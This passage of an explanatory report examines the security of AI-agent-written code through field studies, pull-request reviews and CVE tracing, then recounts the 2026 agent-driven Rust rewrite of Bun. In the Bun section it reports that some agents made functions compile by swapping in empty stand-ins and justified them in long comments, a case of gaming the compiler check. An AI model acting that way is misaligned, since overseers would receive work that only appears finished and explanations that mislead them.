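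For security fixes, the interval includes 1. The data are compatible with agents' lines needing anywhere from 18 percent fewer such fixes than people's lines to 75 percent more. This does not show that the two are equally safe. Security fixes are rare, and vulnerabilities often take years to surface, so a 13-month study could easily miss a real difference.

The result for ordinary bugs is clearer. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of the lines written by agents and 2.7 percent of those written by people. People made more than half of the repairs to agents' code. Each additional 10 percentage points of agent code in a project was associated with about 8 percent higher odds that a commit the following month was a correction. A project that adopts agents may be changing in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the agents' code caused the extra corrections.

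Xia and Miller also compared projects by how often they merged pull requests without review. For every additional 10 percentage points in the share merged without review, lines written by agents were changed about 6 percent more often relative to lines written by people. This is the closest the study comes to measuring the effect of unread code, but the result includes changes of every kind, even harmless ones. The six project characteristics in their model together explained only 6 percent of the variation between projects.

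### Pull requests: some weaknesses are rarer in agent code

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used older data and reached a result more favourable to agents. The data came from AIDev, a public dataset that labels pull requests with the agent that opened them. The study covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). The human pull requests came only from repositories that agents also worked on.

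Kraishan was able to search the lines added in 8,933 Python, JavaScript or TypeScript pull requests for text patterns that suggest eight types of weakness. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's. Hardcoded credentials, such as a password written directly into the code, appeared in 0.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 2.2 percent of people's. Agents also less often used commands that run text as code, which are dangerous if an attacker can supply the text. None of the eight weaknesses was clearly more common in agents' code.

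The average combines products with very different rates. OpenAI's Codex, which supplied about 59 percent of the agent pull requests in this analysis, had a rate of 2.5 percent. Claude Code's rate was 9.5 percent, about twice the human rate, but that is only about 23 of 241 pull requests. Its pull requests were also much longer, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people, and a longer change has more places for a weakness to occur. Per line, the differences between each agent and people were negligible.

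### Why 3.8 and 1.14 can both be right

| Study | Sign of agent authorship | Unit | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Session logs, line by line | New Semgrep warnings per 1,000 added lines | 3.8 times as many when the agent wrote at least 99% |
| Xia and Miller | Names and tags in commits | New Semgrep warnings per changed line of source code | 1.14 times as many |
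| Kraishan | Labels on pull requests | Pull requests with at least one risky pattern | 2.9% against 4.6% |

Human involvement probably accounts for much of the difference between 3.8 and 1.14. Xia and Miller count a commit as an agent's if it carries the agent's signature, however much of it a person wrote, so their sample mixes vibe coding with joint work. In the session logs, joint work had only about 1.2 times the human-only rate, so a sample of mostly joint work would produce a ratio close to Xia and Miller's 1.14.

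Their human code is also less purely human, since developers may have accepted an AI tool's suggestions or pasted in its answers without leaving a trace. This hidden AI code pulls the ratio towards 1. If agent code really had twice as many warnings per line as human code, and AI had written 30 percent of the supposedly human code, the measured ratio would be 2 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.5. But this can't be the whole explanation, because hidden AI code would have to make up 83 percent of the human sample to turn a true ratio of 3.8 into 1.14.

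The mix of projects can create a gap even where agents and people write equally safe code. Here is an invented example with two projects:

| Project | Warnings per 1,000 lines, whoever writes them | Human lines | Agent lines | Human warnings | Agent warnings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful | 0.1 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Careless | 0.5 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 5 | 45 |
| Both | | 100,000 | 100,000 | 14 | 46 |

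Agents do exactly as well as people within each project, but their overall rate is 3.3 times as high because they wrote most of the carelessly written project. Xia and Miller's model reduces this distortion by giving each repository its own baseline. Baumann and colleagues pooled the lines from all projects, so their ratio may partly reflect the kinds of project in which people vibe-code.

Differences in tasks and authors can distort the comparison in the same way. Kraishan suggests that people may give agents small, well-specified jobs, and many such jobs carry no risk of leaking a password because they don't involve one. An experienced developer may give an agent routine work and check its permission rules, while a beginner may let it design the whole login system. None of the three studies assigned tasks at random, so their results can't separate the agent's skill from its user's choices.

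For an active project where people still take part in the work, 1.14 is the better guide. The 3.8 is rougher, but it comes from vibe coding, the kind of coding that is growing fastest. In the session logs, vibe coding rose from under 20 percent of sessions in February to over 50 percent in recent months.

### What a scanner warning is worth

All three comparisons count patterns in code rather than confirmed vulnerabilities. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, many of Semgrep's warnings were false alarms. An early version of Kraishan's search for unsafe file paths matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold until he corrected the search.

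False alarms would matter less if they were equally common in agent and human code, but no one has shown that they are. Agents may favour a style that triggers a particular rule, or one that avoids it.

The flaws that scanners miss may matter more. Scanners are poor at detecting when a permission check is missing, and agents often left such checks out in the benchmarks. If agents do the same in real projects, a ratio based on scanner warnings understates the problem.

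### Rate times volume

A small difference in rate can accompany a large rise in the number of flaws, because agents also increase the amount of code. Suppose a company's developers write code that produces 100 scanner findings a year. With agents, the company produces three times as much code at 1.14 times the human rate:

```text
100 findings × 3 (amount of code) × 1.14 (rate) = 342 findings
```

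Of the 242 additional findings, 200 would occur even if agents wrote code as safely as people. If 20 of the original 100 findings were severe, the number of severe findings would rise to about 91, given the ratio of 1.51 for severe findings.

| Agents' rate relative to people's | Findings from the same amount of code | Findings from three times as much code |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-third | 33 | 100 |
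| Equal | 100 | 300 |
| 1.14 times | 114 | 342 |
| 3.8 times | 380 | 1,140 |

To triple its output without adding findings, the company would need agents whose code had a third as many findings per line as code written by people. None of the three field studies found a rate close to that. Otherwise, the company must catch the extra flaws before release, using a review process designed for a third as much code.

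A rate per line can also make agents look safer than they are. If an agent writes 200 lines for a feature that a person would write in 100, an equal rate per line means twice as many flaws in that feature. But some of the additional code may be small scripts that no attacker can reach.

There is some evidence that the total does rise in practice. A study by He et al., summarised by Xia and Miller, examined the adoption of the AI coding tool Cursor across 807 repositories. Development sped up at first, but scanner warnings also increased and stayed higher after the speed gain faded.

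### How people review agents' security changes

Reviewers partly determine how many of these flaws reach users. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, examined what happens when an agent proposes a security-related change. They used the same 33,596 agent pull requests as Kraishan, searched the titles and descriptions for security terms and checked the matches by hand. That left 1,293 pull requests, just under 4 percent. Many added tests, documentation or better error handling rather than fixing a specific vulnerability.

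Projects merged about 62 percent of the security pull requests they had decided on, compared with roughly 77 percent of the agents' other pull requests. Siddiq and colleagues take the gap as a sign of closer human scrutiny, but their figures for individual agents suggest a more ordinary explanation for most of it.

| Agent | Share of its pull requests about security | Merged, security | Merged, other |
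|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Codex | 1.3% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 5.0% | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Devin | 7.6% | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 10.0% | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| Claude Code | 14.6% | 58.6% | 73.6% |

Codex opened nearly two-thirds of all the pull requests. Projects accepted most of them, and very few were about security. Copilot and Devin opened about two-thirds of the security pull requests, and projects rejected their work much more often than Codex's. If projects had accepted each agent's security pull requests at the same rate as its others, they would have merged about 64 percent of the security pull requests, only two or three points more than they did. Reviewers' caution about security therefore explains little of the overall gap in acceptance between security pull requests and the rest. Claude Code is an exception, though its result rests on fewer than 70 security pull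 requests.

Security changes also waited longer for a decision, although the mix of agents may explain part of that too. Rejection was more strongly associated with long descriptions and complicated changes than with whether a change concerned security.

Other studies of agents' pull requests give little reason to think reviewers reliably catch the dangerous ones. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' security patches often repeated a few weaknesses, including injection flaws and unsafe file paths. Projects merged many of the flawed patches while rejecting others over minor issues. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that drew no discussion. About 98.5 percent of them left the number of detected vulnerabilities unchanged, and whether a pull request added or removed vulnerabilities made no difference to its chance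 of acceptance.

### Tracing public vulnerabilities back to AI

Some flaws get past both scanners and reviewers and end up in public catalogues. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a project at a university laboratory for systems security, tries to find out which of these began in AI-written code. The method works backwards from the repair:

1. The Radar collects public security advisories, including CVEs and entries in GitHub's own database.
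2. It looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
3. It uses Git's "blame" function, which shows the commit that last changed each line, to find where the faulty code came from.
4. It searches that earlier commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
5. A language model examines the vulnerability and judges whether the AI-assisted commit really caused it.

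The fifth step is necessary because a commit may have touched the same file without introducing the flaw. The model can be wrong, and blame sometimes points to the wrong commit, as Vibe Security Radar acknowledges on its methods page. Blame works best when the fix replaces a faulty line. If the fix only adds a missing permission check, there may be no faulty line to trace.

The Radar linked 6 CVEs to AI-generated code in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, a statement from April 2026, adds about 18 cases from 2025, for a total of 74. The Radar's dashboard, which covers 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, shows 78, of which 43 were high or critical.

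Several entries on the dashboard are permission failures, which scanners tend to miss. In MyTube, a stranger could become an administrator by registering a passkey, a replacement for a password (CVE-2026-33890). OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had an add-on that could restrict access to users on an approved list. If the list was empty, the add-on let people in instead of keeping everyone out (CVE-2026-31998). Another OpenClaw add-on recognised approved users by their display names, which an attacker could copy (CVE-2026-32021).

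The true number of AI-caused vulnerabilities is almost certainly higher. The Radar scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24 percent of them had a fix it could analyse. It can't examine closed-source software or recognise an AI tool that left no signature. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the OpenClaw project had more than 300 advisories and seemed to be heavily vibe-coded, but most traces of AI were gone, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. From projects like this, Zhao estimated that the real total was 5 to 10 times the count, or roughly 370 to 740 cases. That is an educated guess, since nobody knows how typical OpenClaw is.

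Vulnerabilities lasted about four years on average in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues. At that rate, developers would fix only about 22 percent of them within a year, so most of the flaws that agents wrote in 2025 would still have been undiscovered in March 2026.

The Radar counts vulnerabilities but doesn't measure how much AI-written code exists, so the rise from 6 to 35 doesn't show that AI code became more dangerous. Growing use of agents would raise the count even if their code stayed equally safe. The ranking of tools also doesn't show which one writes the most dangerous code. Claude Code and Copilot account for most cases, but Zhao says this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures. A single project can also change the total substantially. OpenClaw supplied about 20 of the 74 confirmed cases and half of the ten newest entries on the dashboard.

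Zhao's team found signs of AI in 78 of 46,831 cases, or about 0.2 percent. Zhao stressed that the remaining cases were not necessarily human-written, so this figure can't be taken as the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI.

Changes in how people search for bugs make later counts even harder to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities on its own, and Epoch AI (2026) recorded a large jump in new reports around that time. By June, 21 organisations were reporting about 1,500 high-severity and critical CVEs in a month, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also attributes part of the growth in CVEs to organisations clearing old backlogs and to closer attention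 to neglected open-source projects. With so many more people and machines searching, the number of CVEs in AI-written code would probably have risen after March even if agents had stopped writing code.

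## 2026: AI agents rewrite working systems in Rust

Google advised leaving most old C and C++ code alone, partly because of the cost of replacing it. That cost fell sharply for at least one large program in May 2026, when AI agents supervised by one engineer took 11 days to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from a language without memory safety into Rust. By September, GitHub had moved the core of its Copilot coding agent to Rust, and Google had used AI to rewrite a C library for reading GIF images.

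### Why companies avoided rewrites

Programmers had long regarded complete rewrites as a mistake. Willison (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, traces this view to Joel Spolsky's April 2000 essay *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely explains why rewrites overran. A team estimates that a rewrite will take nine months, but its colleagues keep adding features to the old version, which the team then has to add to the new one. After 15 months the rewrite is still unfinished, so the company stops all new feature work for two months and finishes after about 18 months, if it is lucky. Users see almost no benefit in the meantime.

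In *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code*, Anthropic estimates that migrating a million lines of code used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years. A project that reproduced only 90 percent of the old behaviour could leave a company worse off than before. Anthropic argues that with agents, at worst, the team deletes the attempt and tries again. Anthropic sells the agents, but the people who did these projects describe the same change.

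Efforts to automate translation began before 2026. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a programme called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust). *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's work on testing whether the translated Rust behaves like the original C.

In December 2025 the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt wrote on LinkedIn that he wanted to remove every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030. His target rate was "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), Hunt edited the post days later to say that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI and that his work was a research project. Less than five months after his post, Bun's rewrite exceeded that rate, though for a single program with an unusually thorough set of tests.

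### The bugs behind Bun's move

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages and prepares code for release. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, as in C. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and runs its coding agent, Claude Code, on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the fullest account of the rewrite. Sumner works for Anthropic and used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5, so the account is also good publicity for his employer.

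Bun was prone to memory errors because it combines two ways of managing memory. A garbage collector manages the memory for JavaScript values, while the Zig code had to free its own. In one bug, a JavaScript program could start compressing data in the background and reset the compressor before the compression finished, which led to a use-after-free. The last Zig version, 1.3.14, fixed that bug, along with a network-code bug that wrote outside permitted memory, a double free in the CSS parser and several memory leaks. Leaks, in which a program never gives memory back, don't break memory safety but can eventually crash a server.

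Sumner's team already ran its tests with a tool that detects memory errors. He considered stricter rules for the Zig code, but reviewers would have had to enforce them, and C++ had the same drawback. In safe Rust, the compiler would reject many of the bugs on his list. Rust also frees memory automatically, while a Zig programmer must request the clean-up wherever it is needed.

Sumner estimates that porting Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. He says the team would never have done it, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing memory bugs one at a time.

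### A rulebook and a table of lifetimes

Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the structure of the Zig code, leaving improvements for later. Before any agent wrote Rust, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in the new language. Claude turned the conversation into a porting guide of about 600 lines. One rule, which Gergely reproduces, covers code that the borrow checker rejects. An agent may first copy the value it needs into a variable, but it may not switch to a raw pointer just to avoid a compiler error.

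Agents could not tell from the guide how long each piece of data had to live. Rust requires this information, but Zig code does not state it. So agents went through every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it and proposed a lifetime, which two other agents then checked. The resulting table had 2,253 rows, according to *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026), an outside analysis made with AI research agents. Agents looked up the relevant rows before translating a file, so those working on different files were less likely to make conflicting assumptions about the same pointer.

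Agents then tested the rules on three of the 1,448 files. Anthropic reports that one agent translated the files by following the rules, another translated them as a senior Rust engineer would, and a third used the differences between the two versions to improve the rules. The test exposed two serious problems that the agents would otherwise have repeated throughout the program.

### 64 agents and 16,000 compiler errors

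For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another agent applied their corrections. Withholding the reasoning helps because a plausible explanation can mislead a reviewer, as it did the Trail of Bits engineer whose tool stopped producing output. But all the agents were Claude, so their blind spots probably overlapped.

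Within two minutes of the full run starting, agents began disrupting one another's work with Git commands. Sumner banned those commands and divided the work among four copies of the project, with 16 agents on each. He also stopped the agents from running the compiler at this stage because it was too slow. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the program worked yet.

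When the compiler finally ran on the reorganised code, it reported about 16,000 errors, which became the agents' work queue. A script grouped the errors by component and file, and the 64 agents fixed and reviewed them in parallel. An error list suits agents because it shows what to do next and when the job is finished.

It also encourages shortcuts. Some agents made functions compile by replacing them with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify doing so. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He handled most problems by changing the instructions and letting the agents redo the work.

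Finally, the rewrite had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and could therefore run against both the Zig and the Rust versions. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. In the first two days of full test runs, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the rewrite on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

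He says nobody skipped or deleted a test. Michaellady found that the tests still changed during the final 48 hours, which weakens them as a fixed standard. At least one change had a good reason, because the test expected an error when a file contained 25,000 nested tables, but the Rust version used less memory for each level and could read the file.

| Bun's rewrite | Figure |
|---|---:|
| Zig code before the rewrite | 535,496 lines |
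| Lines added by the merge | 1,009,272 |
| Time from start to merge | 11 days |
| Model usage at Anthropic's list prices | about $165,000 |
| Known regressions by 8 July, all since fixed | 19 |
| Bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixed by 8 July | 128 |

### What Sumner read

Sumner read the porting guide and the lifetime table. For most of the 11 days he also read the agents' output, looking for problems in the process. Before merging, he checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and the Rust, and read "a lot of the code" himself with the two versions side by side. He confirmed that the tests were really running and tried some commands on his own machine.

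He doesn't say how many lines "a lot" was, but it must have been a minority of the code. At 400 lines an hour, a person needs about 2,500 hours to read a million lines, and there are only 264 hours in 11 days. Comparing a close translation with its original may be faster than ordinary review, but not ten times faster, and he also had to sleep and manage 64 agents. Michaellady adds that no other person formally approved the change.

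The commit history also supports this. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* separates the commits by their recorded time zones, attributing 6,667 to the agents' server and 88 to Sumner's own computer. Many of Sumner's commits concern architecture and the build system.

### One error caught, one missed

Among the bugs that reviewing agents caught was a piece of code that closed a pipe, a channel that carries data between programs. Shortened, it looked like this:

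```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(on_pipe_close);   // libuv will finish closing it later
}                                // Rust frees the pipe here
```

When asked to close a pipe, the C library libuv keeps the pipe's address, finishes closing it a moment later and then calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the memory. But Rust has already freed `pipe` by then, because it goes out of scope at the closing brace. Libuv would have used freed memory, and `on_pipe_close` would then have freed it a second time.

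The code compiled because the compiler cannot detect that a C library has kept an address. Rust's automatic clean-up, which was supposed to prevent such bugs, caused this one by freeing the pipe before libuv had finished with it. Zig has no automatic clean-up, so the equivalent Zig lines would not have freed it early. The fix stops Rust from freeing the pipe automatically and leaves that to `on_pipe_close`.

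A different mistake got through the compiler, the reviewing agents and the tests. Both languages let programmers assert that something is true, so that the program stops if it isn't:

```text
Zig:    assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:   debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

The two lines look alike but behave differently in release builds. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always runs `insertStale` to get its argument. Rust removes a `debug_assert!` from release builds, including any code inside it. The call to `insert_stale` adds a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page while a developer edits it. Without that call, refreshing broke for some projects in the released program. Debug builds behaved correctly, so testing one would not have revealed the bug. The safe way to write this is to call the function first, store its result and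 then assert something about the result.

Sumner says most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, the Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text, while the Rust function that replaced it stopped the program.

Another regression came from a placeholder that an agent left in the translation. The agent had set the size of a storage block to 64, where the Zig code used 2,048, with a comment marking the value as temporary. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. It also exposed an old off-by-one error copied from the Zig code. Bun's Mac and Linux builds had previously run without bounds checks, so the error could have caused writes outside permitted memory. Rust stopped the program instead, which is still a failure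 for the user but much less useful to an attacker.

### Why Bun's 4 percent differs from Android's

By July Bun had about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering roughly 27,000 of its 780,000 lines of Rust. Sumner calls this about 4 percent, though the rounded figures give 3.5. The Android team also reports about 4 percent, with only one known memory-safety vulnerability in its Rust code. This might suggest that Bun's Rust is about as safe.

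Both shares measure lines inside unsafe blocks, but the blocks serve different purposes. Android's developers wrote new Rust and kept unsafe code to small areas, which they reviewed with extra care. Bun's agents copied the structure of a program that managed memory by hand. Bun has an unsafe keyword every 60 lines on average, so a reviewer can't concentrate on a few risky places.

Much of the unsafe code is also avoidable. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI agents produced a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300 of them. Most of the others would stay because Bun depends on C and C++ libraries, including its JavaScript engine. If the removable blocks are average in length, removing them would reduce the share of unsafe code to about 1 percent. The number of unsafe blocks had hardly changed by July.

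A more basic problem is that the share says nothing about whether the remaining safe code is really safe. Rust programmers call a function sound if no safe code can use it to cause undefined behavior. A bug report in May showed that Bun's `PathString`, which stores file paths, was unsound. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* describes the steps, which amount to this:

```rust
let path = PathString::init(&bytes);  // records where bytes is stored
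drop(bytes);                          // frees that memory
path.slice();                         // returns a reference to freed memory
```

None of these lines needs the word `unsafe`, and the compiler accepts them all. The fault is in unsafe code inside `PathString`, which discards information about how long `bytes` will live. Safe code elsewhere in Bun could therefore have caused a use-after-free. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) says the proposed fix was to mark the `init` function as unsafe, which makes each caller responsible for keeping the memory alive. The fix would increase the amount of code marked unsafe but make the code easier to check, so a lower unsafe count isn't always better.

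The reporter found the bug with Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and detects undefined behavior. Bun has since begun running Miri on a growing part of its code. According to Miri's documentation, a clean result covers only the runs that Miri observed and can't prove that a function is sound.

Translation also created errors that the Zig version did not have. When a Rust function holds a reference that lets it change a value, the compiler may assume that nothing else will access that value, so it can keep a copy in the processor instead of rereading memory. But many Bun functions call JavaScript code, which may call back into Bun and change the value. The original function then continues with an outdated copy and may miss, for example, that a connection has closed.

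Michaellady reports that Bun's agents searched for this problem before the merge and found 277 suspicious places. They read the processor instructions the compiler had produced and confirmed 23 cases where the program would misbehave. Another 46 broke Rust's rules but happened to produce working instructions. The team changed how Bun generates many of these functions, which addressed the cause more broadly, and fixed 22 of the 23 confirmed cases. The other was still there two days after the merge.

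### Kelley's objections

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be enough reason to trust a million lines of "unreviewed slop". The code lacked full human review, but two agents checked every change and Sumner read some of it.

Kelley's point about the tests is harder to dismiss, because all 19 regressions got past them. Sumner would presumably answer that this time the tests only had to show that the Rust version behaved like the Zig one, while the compiler dealt with memory errors. This works for safe Rust. In unsafe code, the compiler leaves much of the memory checking to the programmer, and neither the tests nor the reviewing agents had ruled out the `PathString` bug. Kelley's objection is therefore strongest for the 27,000 unsafe lines and the code that relies on them.

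He also disputes how much of the improvement came from Rust. Bun's program file for Linux shrank from 88 to 70 megabytes, but only 6.8 megabytes of the reduction came with the initial rewrite, and Sumner himself attributes most of that to Bun's overuse of a Zig feature. The new version is 2 to 5 percent faster because the compiler can optimise Rust and C++ code together, but Kelley says Zig always offered the same option.

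The case for Rust is stronger on memory leaks. In Sumner's test, building a project 2,000 times used 6,745 megabytes of memory in the old version and 609 in the new one. His team had tried a similar fix in Zig but did not trust it enough to merge it.

Kelley argues that projects eliminate bugs mainly by devoting engineers to the task, and cites TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig. In *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), AkitaOnRails accepts that restructuring the Zig code was an option, but considers Sumner's choice reasonable and his procedure careful. Sumner says that Bun fuzzed its Zig version around the clock, but Kelley says Bun's team told Zig's developers that it did no fuzzing.

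### What surfaced after the merge

Within two days of the merge, Bun's developers patched 36 security problems that an attacker could reach, in areas from the package manager to the database drivers. Michaellady's analysis doesn't establish how many came from the translation and how many were already in the Zig version. The patch also shows the risk of automatic repair. The developers dropped three of the automatically applied fixes because one introduced a use-after-free, another kept a reference to data that might not live long enough, and the third did not stop the attack it was meant to stop.

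A week after the merge, the team also fixed a rare crash that occurred when Bun translated many files at once, according to Changelog's *Security hardening and crash fixes land* (2026). By July the team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review and run Bun's parsers on 100 billion generated inputs. This fuzzing led to about 15 fixes, which people reviewed.

Evidence from everyday use is more encouraging. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. In July, Willison searched his copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the new version. The database company Prisma tested both versions on a script that leaked memory. The Zig version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version stayed near 118 megabytes through 4,096 rounds. A fault that had blocked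 Prisma's database connections after a server resumed from a pause also disappeared.

*Bun 1.4* (2026) announced the first stable Rust version of Bun on 20 August. It lists more than 2,900 fixed issues, but that figure covers all work since version 1.3.0, much of it unrelated to the change of language. Sumner's count of 19 regressions ends six weeks before the stable release, which would have been the first Rust version many users received.

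### GitHub and Google took smaller steps

GitHub replaced the runtime behind its Copilot agent piece by piece. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Stephen Toub describes more than 800,000 lines of production Rust and says a rewrite of that size was not affordable before agents. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests. A standard interface let the old TypeScript code and the new Rust code run together, so GitHub could keep releasing updates. If one piece caused a problem, the team had a much smaller change to examine than Bun's.

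InfoQ says that people reviewed the work, which could mean anything from a full reading to a quick look. The average pull request contained at least 6,250 lines of new Rust. Reading all of it at 400 lines an hour would have taken three or four people working full-time for the whole 14.5 weeks. GitHub is large enough to have arranged that, but we can't tell from the number of pull requests alone whether it did.

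The security benefit also differed, because TypeScript was already memory-safe and GitHub had no large class of memory errors to remove from its own code. It gained speed instead, reporting in August that Copilot's command-line tool had become significantly faster (GitHub, 2026). The same applies to Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how its runtime moved from Python to Rust while the service was live. Moving programs like these to Rust can even add a small risk if the new code contains unsafe blocks.

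Google chose a better target for memory safety: giflib, a C library that has been reading GIF images since 1989 and that programs often use on files from strangers. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used AI to help rewrite it in Rust. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the main check was differential fuzzing, in which a tool gives the old and new versions the same generated inputs and compares their behavior. The Rust version was as fast as the original, but Google's team concluded that AI translations still need human oversight.

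| | Bun | Copilot runtime | giflib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | Zig, manual memory | TypeScript, memory-safe | C, manual memory |
| Main checks | Compiler, existing tests, two reviewing agents | Automated tests, gradual replacement | Differential fuzzing |
| Human reading | The guide, the lifetime table and part of the code | Review of pull requests | Human oversight of the translation |
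| Result | Fewer leaks and crashes, 19 known regressions by July | A faster command-line tool | Memory-safe replacement at the same speed |

Differential fuzzing would probably have helped Bun too. Bun's tests covered only cases somebody had thought to write, and michaellady criticises the project for not comparing the two versions directly. A fuzzer that fed both versions text of random lengths would soon have produced an odd number of bytes, which Zig ignored and Rust did not. The method is harder to apply to a program that opens network connections and runs other programs than to a library that turns a file into a picture. It also treats the old version as correct, so someone must decide what to do when the old version has the bug.

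### What the new price includes

Gergely compares Bun's $165,000 bill with one engineer's yearly base salary at a mid-sized technology company. At that rate, three engineers working for a year would have cost about $495,000 in salaries, so the agents cut the cost by about two-thirds. They cut the time by far more, from a year to 11 days, which removed the main obstacle to a rewrite: having to give up a year of other improvements.

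Headlines credited GitHub's port to one engineer and $120,000 worth of model usage, but Jovanović (2026) questions that account in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. If the figure is right, the port cost 15 cents per line of Rust, almost the same as Bun's 16 cents per added line. Neither figure includes salaries or the reviewers' time.

Bun's bill also covers only the work up to the merge. A commenter in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a discussion on a Zig forum, argues that a traditional rewrite would have ended with well-structured Rust, whereas Bun still has to pay for that restructuring. The timeline supports part of this argument. Bun took 109 days, or 15.6 weeks, to get from the first day of the rewrite to the first stable release, slightly longer than GitHub's whole port. Some of that time went into new features, but the 11 days cover only the part of the job that agents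 did fastest.

Agents also change how people plan a migration, because translating a whole program is now inexpensive enough to do more than once. Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic's Labs team, moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He discarded the first two full translations, improving the rules after each, and kept the third. Few teams would have paid people to write two versions just to learn from them. He had no suitable test suite, so agents compared the old and new programs in seven realistic situations.

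### What happens to the advantage of old code

A lower price weakens one of Google's two arguments against rewriting. The other was that old code has already lost most of its vulnerabilities, and a rewrite may introduce new ones. Suppose a C program starts with 1,000 vulnerabilities, 700 of them memory errors. The table shows how many remain after ten years at two of the rates that Alexopoulos and colleagues found or Google used.

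| Average lifetime of a vulnerability | All vulnerabilities left | Memory errors left |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.5 years, as in Android and Chromium | 18 | 13 |
| 7 years, as in OpenSSL | 240 | 168 |

A translation into entirely safe Rust would remove the memory errors and, if faithful, keep the other flaws. In the first case, the translation improves security only if it introduces fewer than 13 new vulnerabilities, however little it costs. In the second, it can introduce up to 167 and still improve security. The best candidates are therefore old libraries that few people have searched for vulnerabilities. The Great Refactor, a proposal from the think tank IFP, would use AI to rewrite widely used but underfunded libraries of this kind.

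Giflib fits that description fairly well. Its maintainers call it very mature code that needs only occasional minor fixes. Yet after more than 35 years, it still had flaws. *CVE-2025-31344* (Pipping, 2025) discusses a newly reported buffer overflow, and in April 2026 a contributor to Gentoo, a version of Linux, submitted a patch for another vulnerability.

The more closely the new code follows the old, the more of the old code's advantage it keeps. Over the years, developers add small corrections for unusual files, faulty servers and odd operating systems. A line-by-line translation keeps most of them, which is probably one reason Bun had tens of regressions rather than thousands. But it also keeps the old way of handling memory, which requires thousands of unsafe blocks. A fresh design in ordinary Rust would need far fewer, but developers could easily leave out a correction whose purpose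 nobody remembers. Sumner's plan is to translate first and then redesign gradually, running the tests after each step.

A rewrite also makes later flaws harder to trace. Bun merged the rewrite's thousands of commits as one, so Git now shows that commit as the origin of almost every translated line. Just before merging, the team removed the porting guide, the lifetime table and its lists of known differences, though michaellady recovered and republished several of them. If someone finds a vulnerability in Bun next year, a method like the Vibe Security Radar's will trace it to the AI-written merge of May 2026, even if Sumner made the mistake by hand in 2021.

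## 2026: the flaws that Rust does not prevent

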